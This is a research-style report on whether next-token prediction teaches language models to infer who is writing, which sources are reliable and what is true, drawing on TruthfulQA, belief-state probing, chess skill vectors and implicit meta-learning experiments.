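# Whether Predicting Text from Many Sources Teaches a Language Model Which Sources Are Reliable and What Is True

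## The question and what an answer would look like

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Before turning it into a chatbot or a coding tool, developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. The people who wrote those documents disagree with one another, make mistakes and sometimes lie, and the training doesn't mark which of their statements are true. The trained models still answer many factual questions correctly. Researchers have not settled whether this is because the training taught them something about which writers are reliable, or about truth itself, or only because correct statements are common in the text.

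### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In next-token prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to each next token, given the text before it. The measure of success is the loss: the average of minus the log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For a document of *m* tokens and a model *D*,

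loss = −(1/*m*) Σ log₂ *D*(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

These next-token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole document. Learning to predict tokens is therefore statistically the same task as learning which documents are likely, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Suppose a document contains the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" and the next token is either "Yes" or "No". Half of the documents with this question are threads on a home-remedies forum, and nine in ten of those continue with "Yes". The other half are hospital leaflets, and nine in ten of those continue with "No". A model that uses only the question gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that also uses spelling and vocabulary to identify the kind of document can give the usual answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is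 then 0.15 bits when that answer appears and 3.32 bits when it does not, or 0.47 bits on average. These losses don't depend on whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and a model must give "Yes" a high probability on the forum to achieve a low loss there.

### Text without an answer key

Next-token prediction has no truth oracle, meaning anything outside the text that supplies correct true-or-false labels. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two statements on COVID vaccines. The CDC, the US public health agency, writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while InfoWars, a conspiracy website, writes that DNA contaminants in them can trigger cancer. Both statements enter the training loss in the same way, as tokens to predict.

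The web also holds fact-checks, retractions and textbooks, which may turn out to be very informative, but a model has to infer how much authority they have. Joshi and colleagues suggest that verdicts from fact-checking sites could help a model to group true statements together. But the word "false" under a claim is one more token to predict, and the model lowers its loss by predicting what that site would write. Conspiracy sites publish debunkings too. To treat a verdict as evidence about the claim, the model would already need evidence that the site is reliable, and training supplies that only through further text. The same is true of a retraction notice, which is a separate document from the withdrawn paper, and copies of that paper may well remain in the collection.

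Human judgement affects training at one point, when developers choose and filter the documents. A filter that favours scientific sources changes which claims appear and how often, but it does not label any of them true or false.

### What "true" means here

A statement is true if it describes the world correctly, no matter who makes it or how many people agree. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test made up of questions about common misconceptions, uses nearly the same standard. It counts "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because the claim holds only within astrology.

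Majority opinion can differ from the truth because most people can share a misconception. Frequency in the text differs from both, since a thousand websites may copy a single press release without adding any new observation. Expert consensus is usually the best guide to truth available, and Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on. But experts can be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, physicians blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until research in the 1980s traced many of them to a bacterium.

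It is hard to test whether a model represents what is true or only what one well-edited source says, because experimenters usually check answers against reference works rather than directly against the world. Each TruthfulQA question, for example, comes with a supporting source, often a Wikipedia page. A model that only reproduced Wikipedia would therefore score very well, and its score could not show whether it represented the truth or just Wikipedia. The official answers are also open to some dispute, since an outside validator who chose between one true and one false answer on 100 of the questions disagreed with the key on 7%.

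In this report, a source is the person, outlet, website or type of document that a text comes from. Its reliability on a topic is the probability that a claim it makes about that topic is true. The topic matters because an astronomer can be highly reliable on orbits and no better than average on diets.

### Three claims of rising strength

The *speaker claim* is that a model infers from a text what kind of source is producing it and predicts accordingly. This claim is enough to explain the knuckle example. An experimenter could test it by changing only the cues to authorship. It would support the claim if the model's predictions shifted in the same direction as the real authors differ, including on subjects where the training text contained nothing by that author. It would count against the claim if the predictions stayed the same, or shifted only where the model could have memorised the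 exact wording.

The *reliability claim* adds that the model represents which sources are more accurate. A model could predict the hospital leaflet and the forum thread equally well without representing that leaflets are right more often. The claim would be supported if the model used a source's track record to weigh its new assertions. Suppose one source in the training text is accurate wherever its statements can be checked against other evidence. The model should then give that source's new assertions more weight, even when a question names no source and a less accurate source repeats the contrary more often. If the model instead gives more weight to assertions that are repeated often or written in a formal tone, regardless of the source's accuracy, that is evidence against the claim.

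The *truth claim* holds that a model represents whether a statement is true separately from what any speaker would say about it. Researchers often look for such a representation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" is weak evidence, because it could be detecting what an encyclopedia would say. Better evidence would be an internal quantity that keeps its value when the prompt switches from the hospital to the forum, and that agrees with the facts where the usual authorities are wrong. A quantity that changes with the speaker, or that repeats the authorities' errors, would point to perspective-modelling, in which the model represents what some speaker would say or believe. If the training text contains no data or argument from which anyone could detect the authorities' mistake,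 a model's failure to detect it is not evidence against the truth claim.

The three claims differ in strength, but a stronger one could be true of a model even if a weaker one is not. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can learn from the underlying rules. A model might therefore represent which arithmetic statements are true without representing anything about how reliable their writers are.

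### Base models and assistants

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The products people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model to act as an assistant, usually with human or automated judgements of its answers. Those judgements partly serve as a truth oracle, though an imperfect one, because a rater who marks down a false answer supplies the kind of label that next-token training lacks.

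An assistant's truthful answers may therefore come from either stage. Post-training may have taught it to prefer true statements, or may have led it to use a distinction between true and false that the base model already had, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. For example, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test their hypothesis that models group truthful sources into a shared persona, but they tested Alpaca, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Mistakes are also ambiguous. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that assistants keep guessing because the usual tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". An assistant's confident mistake may come from that incentive, in which case it is little evidence of what its base model represents.

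### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

The best-known early evidence concerned base models. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, and put them to models of several sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-3. They wanted to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high likelihood on the training text. They reasoned that a larger model, because it fits its training text better, should make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as errors in multiplication, but more imitative ones.

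The results matched the expectation. The smallest GPT-3 model answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror with remarks about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The table gives the percentages that human judges assigned.

| GPT-3 model (parameters) and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, default prompt | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
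| 1.3 billion, default prompt | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion, default prompt | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion, default prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time. The decline in the first column is partly due to the scoring, which counts "No comment" and irrelevant remarks as true, because the small model failed to answer more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, while the share that were both false and informative rose from about 58% to about 79%. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which removes the option of saying nothing, and no model did significantly better than chance.

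Another worry is that Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding ones that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, says this lowers that GPT-3 model's score but reports the same downward trend in other model families. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those versions, so the form of the questions was not the main problem.

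This is limited evidence on the three claims. It shows that better prediction does not by itself make a model's answers truer, but it leaves open whether the network represented the truth and still produced the popular answer, which its training rewards. The last two rows of the table give the speaker claim some support, since the same network's share of true answers ranged from 12.5% to 58.1% depending on the text placed before the question. However, much of the gain from the "helpful" prompt came from non-committal answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

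Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and the trend began to reverse. At the largest sizes, Gopher, a model from Anthropic and OpenAI's InstructGPT all improved slowly with scale. Most of this was not evidence about plain next-token prediction. InstructGPT had learned from human preferences, and Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if a prompt encouraging honesty were always present, and without that step its performance fell with scale, as it had in earlier models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports similar reversals on tasks that don't test truthfulness. Of eleven tasks where larger models had done worse, Google's PaLM models recovered on six at the largest size.

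In January 2025, Lin, Chua and Evans wrote in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that recent base models, too, seemed to improve with scale. They were unsure whether this held for the original test, in which models write out their answers. They also found that base models scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the assistants' truthfulness. The reversal in base models is the more interesting result here, but nobody has established its cause. Larger models may make better use of the differences between sources, but cleaner training text would produce the same improvement, and so would training on the test's answers, which have been public since 2021.

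Multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA can be answered with better-than-chance accuracy without reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version this way. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one, and judged that the strongest model they tried on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) describes a classifier that picks out the true answers in that version with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The classifier never processes the question and uses only six surface features, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A cleaned subset of 476 of the 790 pairs reduces its accuracy to 52.2% and largely preserves the ranking of models. A high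 score on the older versions is now weak evidence that a model is truthful, and even weaker evidence about what next-token prediction teaches.

### Repeated and invented falsehoods

The arthritis answer is a falsehood that people wrote and the model repeats. Models also make up falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an assistant, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Errors like these need not come from an unreliable source.

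Kalai and Vempala proved this for an idealised case. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the facts are arbitrary, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen. They also assume that the model is close to calibrated, meaning that information it generates with a given probability appears in real text about that often. Some facts will be missing from any training set, and a calibrated model must give new statements roughly as much probability as those missing facts have in the language at large. It cannot distinguish the true new statements from the far more numerous plausible false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

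The size of the missing part can be estimated from the training text by a method that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. One takes the number of facts that appear exactly once and divides by the number of documents, *n*. Call the result *MF*. Under a regularity assumption, which says roughly that no unseen statement is much likelier than the rest, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

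rate of invention ≥ *MF* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

If there are a million posts about lunches and half of them state something that appears nowhere else, the last term is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then make up at least 49% of its statements about lunch, provided that possible false lunches vastly outnumber real ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

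The result depends heavily on its regularity assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that in a more general form of the bound, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound is uninformative. The original result also gives no statistical reason for a model to invent answers about facts that appear many times in the training text or that follow from rules. Nor does it make invention unavoidable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never err, though it would predict text poorly.

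A count of a model's errors is therefore weak evidence for or against the three claims unless we know where the errors came from. A model could judge every source in its training text perfectly and still make up people's birthdays. Only falsehoods that a source asserted can show whether the model gives that source too much weight.

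## How predicting text rewards working out who is speaking

In the knuckle example, a model lowered its loss by working out which kind of document it was reading. The size of such a gain depends on how much the sources differ, and one can calculate it exactly in small cases.

### The prediction as a mixture

Suppose that every document comes from one of several sources. The probability of the next token is then a weighted average of what the sources would write:

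P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(*s* | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, *s*).

The sum runs over all sources. The first factor, P(*s* | text so far), is the probability that source *s* is writing this document, given the text so far. Before the first token, this probability equals the source's share of all documents. The second factor is the probability that source *s* would write the token in question next, given the same text.

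Evidence about the author enters through the first factor. After each token, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each source:

new P(*s*) = old P(*s*) × P(token | text so far, *s*) ÷ P(token | text so far).

A source gains weight when it was more likely than the average to write the token that appeared. Both formulas are identities of probability theory that describe the best possible predictions. A network could produce those predictions without computing the sum.

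### One earlier answer

Suppose again that the home-remedies forum answers "Yes" to each question about folk beliefs 90% of the time, and the hospital leaflets 10% of the time. This time, spelling and vocabulary don't reveal the source, so the only clue is how the same document answered an earlier question about folk beliefs. Suppose also that, for a given source, the answers are independent of one another.

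Before any answer appears, each source has a weight of 0.5. The probability of "Yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the loss is 1 bit. If the first answer is "Yes", multiplying each weight by the probability that the source would write "Yes" gives 0.45 for the forum and 0.05 for the leaflets. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the next answer is also "Yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The loss on that answer is 0.29 bits if it is "Yes" and 2.47 bits if it is "No", so the expected loss is 0.68 bits. By symmetry, the expected loss is the same if the first answer is "No".

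| Earlier answers | How often this happens | Weight of the forum | Probability that the next answer is "Yes" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One "Yes" | 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| One "No" | 50% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Two "Yes" | 41% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 18% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two "No" | 41% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

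A single earlier answer provides about 60% of the possible reduction in loss. After two earlier answers, the loss averages 0.59 bits, and with more it approaches 0.47 bits, the loss of a model given the source from the start.

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of calculation on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In one of their data sets, each sequence recorded the flips of one of two biased coins. During training, the networks' loss at each position approached the theoretical curve.

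They also trained networks on larger bags of coins and then tested them on a fair coin. With three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the expected loss on the fair coin starts at 1 bit and rises to 1.02 bits after the first flip, because a single head makes the 75% coin look more likely. The loss falls again after enough flips. A model can therefore mistake a source with moderate habits for a more extreme one early in a document, and its loss on one source depends on which other sources were in the training text. With very many coins, the extra loss from not knowing which coin is being flipped roughly halves each time the sequence doubles in length.

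Some sources are much easier to identify. In another data set, half the sequences mentioned a Mr. Dursley and the other half a Mr. Wonka. Once the name had appeared in a sequence, the trained network predicted the right name with high confidence. Riechers and colleagues expect natural text to combine both patterns, with a reader or model narrowing down first the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude.

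### Does good prediction require a model of sources?

Next-token prediction doesn't strictly require a model to represent who is speaking, because minimizing the loss determines the model's outputs but not how it computes them. The expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones for every text that can occur in the training distribution. An enormous lookup table with one entry for every possible text would also reach this minimum. No real network could hold such a table, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, which is a practical reason to expect a more compact summary. But the summary need not take the form that a researcher looks for. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of the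 paper's prediction tasks perfectly, yet the probabilities of the hidden states do not appear in its activations in the linear form found in the trained networks.

Minimizing the loss also gives a model no reason to distinguish sources that would write the same text. Suppose one forum member sincerely believes in a remedy and another is lying to sell it, but both would write exactly the same posts. A model that treats them as one source predicts those posts just as well. This matters for the stronger claims, because modeling a writer's honesty or knowledge can lower the loss only to the extent that those traits affect what the person writes.

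If the two members would write the same next word but diverge a page later, the model needs access to the evidence that distinguishes them by the time they diverge. A recurrent network reads a text once and carries forward a fixed-size memory, so it would have to store that evidence in advance. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is less direct for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens.

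Real networks do not reach the optimum. A small network may predict better by using its limited capacity for grammar and common phrases, which help with nearly every token, than for distinctions between authors, which help with a few. Architecture also affects how a network updates its beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined small transformers and found that the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, makes only an approximate update. It starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, as if that token were the only evidence. In a full Bayesian update, the effect of one token depends on the others. The activations after the attention step differed visibly from the Bayesian ideal, and the network's next step brought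 them close to it.

### Belief states inside trained networks

Whether networks hold such probabilities internally is a question for experiment. Researchers have mostly studied it with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. If η is the current list, the list after token *x* is

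η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the process, starting in one state, emits *x* and moves to another. This update extends the one from the knuckle example by allowing the hidden state to change. A fixed author is the special case in which the state never changes.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such processes and never showed them the hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of cases they held back from fitting. When they shuffled which activations were paired with which belief states, the pattern collapsed to the centre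 of the triangle.

In Mess3, however, the correct next-token probabilities alone determine the belief state, so a network that represented only its next prediction would pass the same test. A second process is more informative because many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that its next prediction did not need, although the linear map recovered them only when it used all layers together.

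These networks were tiny, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations would change the predictions accordingly. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six larger, openly available language models, with up to about nine billion parameters, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing the encoded belief with a different one shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not.

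Part of the fit behind the high R² values doesn't reflect the full belief state, because sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high values for most processes. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues present in most detail, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a simple readout from the activations gave better predictions than the model's own output. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could learn to predict well, so it is unclear how common belief-state representations are in ordinary text.

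Neither set of experiments examined a network's activations for the identity of an author. The coin experiments used separate sources but measured only the loss, and the belief-state experiments examined activations but used one process at a time.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) studied a toy problem involving an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, without giving it any information about the authors.

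A linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token of a new article. When the network generated its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believes both. When Andreas then started the network in the average state from A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, although it had not been trained for this kind of control. The network learned which statements belong together even though the collection as a whole contradicted itself.

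Andreas argues that ordinary language models do something similar, only partially and less reliably. People's beliefs and aims determine what they write, so a model that predicts their text well may come to represent approximate versions of those beliefs and aims. He gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so a model cannot rely on having seen the sentence before. To continue it plausibly, the model needs some idea of what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

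Andreas's best evidence from real text is a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activation of a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Sentiment is much simpler than a set of beliefs, though, and reviewers state it openly. Andreas calls the findings narrow and notes that models of the time often contradicted themselves within a single passage, which a good model of one coherent author should not do.

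### Player skill in chess records

Chess offers a harder test, because the records come from real people and don't state the players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks saw only the moves, in standard notation, without rules, a board or player ratings, and learned to predict the next character. More than 99% of the moves they then made were legal, and in a sample of 100 of their games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

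Players on such sites have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, not much better than the 215 points for a probe on a network with random weights, because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900. He therefore switched to an easier question, whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer network and 88.6% for the 8-layer one. Probes on random networks with the same architectures were right 69.3% and 70.2% of the time.

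A random network passes on some features of its input, and a probe can use them, so the 70% reflects information that is available without training the network. Only the further 20 points or so are evidence that training taught the networks something about skill.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. To check whether this network used the information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then took the difference. He added this "skill vector" to the network's activations, or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the percentage of points won, with a draw counting as half.

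| Network and starting position | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drop in the last column is less informative than the improvement, since many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. Karvonen limited this problem by using only changes that left more than 98% of moves legal. An improvement is much harder to explain as damage. After random openings, the larger network won 2.6 times as many points with the skill vector as without it, so it must have been able to play better than it was playing.

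The mixture formula suggests why the network played below its ability. Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the best prediction is more weak moves. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The smaller gain from the normal starting position also fits this explanation. The average rating in the training games was 1,690, so the network was already predicting fairly strong players there.

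The results in the table are the best from several settings, so they may overstate how reliably the method works. The vector may also represent the quality of the moves so far rather than the player's skill. If the two lead to the same predictions, training doesn't push the network to distinguish them. Still, the results are good evidence, in a narrow setting, that predicting text rewards working out who is speaking. The network inferred an unstated property of whoever was producing the text, and changing that internal estimate changed what it wrote.

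Allie, the chess model in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), doesn't provide such evidence, because every game it trained on began with both players' ratings. It can closely match the strength of human opponents, but it learns from labelled sources and doesn't have to infer anyone's skill.

### Identity and traits in ordinary prose

Research on ordinary prose has mainly shown that language models can infer facts about authors when asked. *SPARC* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Staab and colleagues that used 520 real Reddit profiles, which human annotators had labelled with eight personal attributes. Language models inferred such attributes from the posts without relying on memorised text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) calls this ability well established. But *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cautions that such studies tend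 to use clean text chosen to contain personal information, whereas most online posts are noisy and may have little to do with the writer's traits.

Models can also recognise individual authors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews a method that uses a language model's probabilities to judge how well a disputed text fits a sample of each candidate's writing. With Llama 3 70B and one sample per author, it picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs, where guessing would give 10%. Another method in the review identified who wrote a piece of computer code about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of candidates, again from one sample each.

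*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that Berman and colleagues tested eleven models in 2025 on attributing quotations and found large differences in accuracy by the speaker's race and gender. The differences were concentrated in cases where a model had to infer the speaker from indirect evidence. The paper's own case study found that six leading models misjudged authors' ages, with poorly calibrated confidence. A model may thus assign a text to the wrong kind of source and base its predictions on that mistake.

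Most of these studies ask a model about the author, which is not what next-token prediction trains it to do. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows how much this can matter. He gave six base models, and post-trained versions of each, German texts by people and by AI systems. The texts included students' chat messages that had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorised those. Linear probes on the activations separated human from AI authors well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of the messages it had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

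A wrong answer about authorship is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information. Laubrock's probes succeeded, but this is not strong evidence that the model learned a concept of authorship. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences also separated the texts well, so the activations might hold little more than those word patterns. The question-and-answer studies also leave out the most direct test of the speaker claim, which would change only the cues to authorship.

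### Why this is not yet a view of what is true

None of the results on inferring a source depend on who is right, and neither do the losses in the knuckle example. Andreas's network would identify its authors equally well whether the propositions in A were true, those in B were true, or neither set was.

Chess differs because winning provides a standard outside the text, and Karvonen's altered network won more games. But it could have done so by predicting what a strong player would do. His experiment does not show whether the network also represents a move as good when it predicts that a weak player will miss it. A later study with simulated weak players came closer to testing this.

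Andreas concludes from this that if a model has learned from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about a proposition, because the beliefs belong only to the individual authors it models. This is right insofar as the loss doesn't require such a belief, since a model can minimize the loss by predicting each author without settling which of them is correct. But the loss doesn't rule out an internal representation of truth either. Many authors describe the same world, and a network might predict all of them more efficiently if it represented some facts about that world once instead of separately for each author.

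## How models learn in training which sources to rely on

A model that works out who is writing can better predict the rest of the document. Whether that writer is usually right matters for predicting other documents that involve the same facts. For example, a biography, a court record and a quiz question may all depend on a date of birth given in an obituary. If the obituary is right, a model that has learned the date from it will predict the other three better.

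### Why reliability can lower the loss

Suppose the railway reached half the small towns in a region in the 1850s and the other half in the 1860s. A county archive states the right decade for 90% of the towns it covers. A travel blog covers the same number of other towns and gets 50% of them right, no better than chance. The training text also contains diaries from every town, which always fit the true decade. A model first trains on the archive and the blog, and later predicts a diary passage that depends on the decade. The table gives the expected loss on that passage in bits.

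| Probability the model gives to the stated decade | Towns in the archive | Towns in the blog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both sources | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 for both sources | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 for the archive, 0.5 for the blog | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A model that treats the sources alike does best by giving each statement a 0.7 probability of being correct, which is the sources' average accuracy. Distinguishing them saves a further 0.15 bits per passage. The difference between reliable and unreliable sources matters more when there are more possible answers. A statement that picks out one of 4,000 equally likely people provides about 12 bits of information if it is certainly correct, but less than a thousandth of a bit if it is certainly wrong, because it then rules out only one person.

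It isn't clear that ordinary training can achieve this saving. In the earlier examples, the evidence about a source and the text to predict were in the same document, so a network could combine them as it read. Here the archive page and the diary appear in separate training steps, perhaps millions of documents apart, and only the model's weights carry information from one to the other. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that step's documents, without estimating whether a statement will help predict other documents.

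A model can also learn to reproduce a statement without drawing on it for anything else. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) say a model has internalized a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to visit the tower to go to Rome. The paper's experiment tests whether a source's past reliability affects how far a model internalizes that source's later statements.

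### Two tags and 4,000 people

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, by training it further on a small data set of their own. They kept next-token prediction as the objective. The data set had six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with aliases made of random characters, so a typical item read "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen".

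Other documents, called definitions, linked the aliases to names. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The two tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them before. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the question-and-answer data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if an unreliable definition linked the alias abc to Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates.

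The first stage of training used 2,800 of the people. Of these, 1,000 had a definition with the reliable tag, 1,000 had one with the unreliable tag, and 800 had no definition and served for comparison. Half of those 800 kept their real names. The model trained on five questions about each person, and the researchers held back the sixth for testing.

The second stage used new people and new aliases, and it contained only definitions. The tags were the model's only clue to which definitions to rely on, and there were no questions to reward it for using that clue. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model all six questions about the new aliases and counted how often its answer was right for the person named in the definition.

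The model answered correctly more often when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant. They averaged it over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people, and the 95% confidence intervals are narrow. When they asked for the name directly, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", accuracy was lower but the difference between the tags was larger.

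Training losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical, so the model had learned to predict the wording of both about equally well, but it used the content of one kind more than the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some researchers pursue it with special algorithms that search for weights from which later training will generalize well. Here, ordinary next-token training produced such weights.

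### Where the effect weakens

In the main experiment, the tags perfectly predicted whether a definition fitted the questions. The researchers weakened this link by adding definitions that broke the pattern. They varied α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that fitted the questions, and kept the share of unreliable-tag definitions that did not fit equal to α. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model internalized a definition according to whether it fitted the answers about its own alias, regardless of its tag. As α rose, the gap in internalization between reliable-tag and unreliable-tag definitions widened.

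At α = 0.95, the model internalized definitions more when they had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than when they had the unreliable tag but agreed with them. A careful reader would not do this, because five answers that are all false of Socrates are enough to show that abc isn't Socrates, however good the source's record. The model had learned something about the tags but gave it too much weight relative to the answers.

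Word order mattered too. The standard order was tag, alias, name. When the alias came after the name, the model did very poorly on questions about names and showed no effect of the tag. This looks like another case of the reversal curse, a known failure in which models trained on "A is B" often don't learn "B is A". With the order alias, name, tag, the effect was absent on questions about names and weak on the ordinary questions. In that order, the model predicts the name before the tag appears, so the tag cannot affect the prediction.

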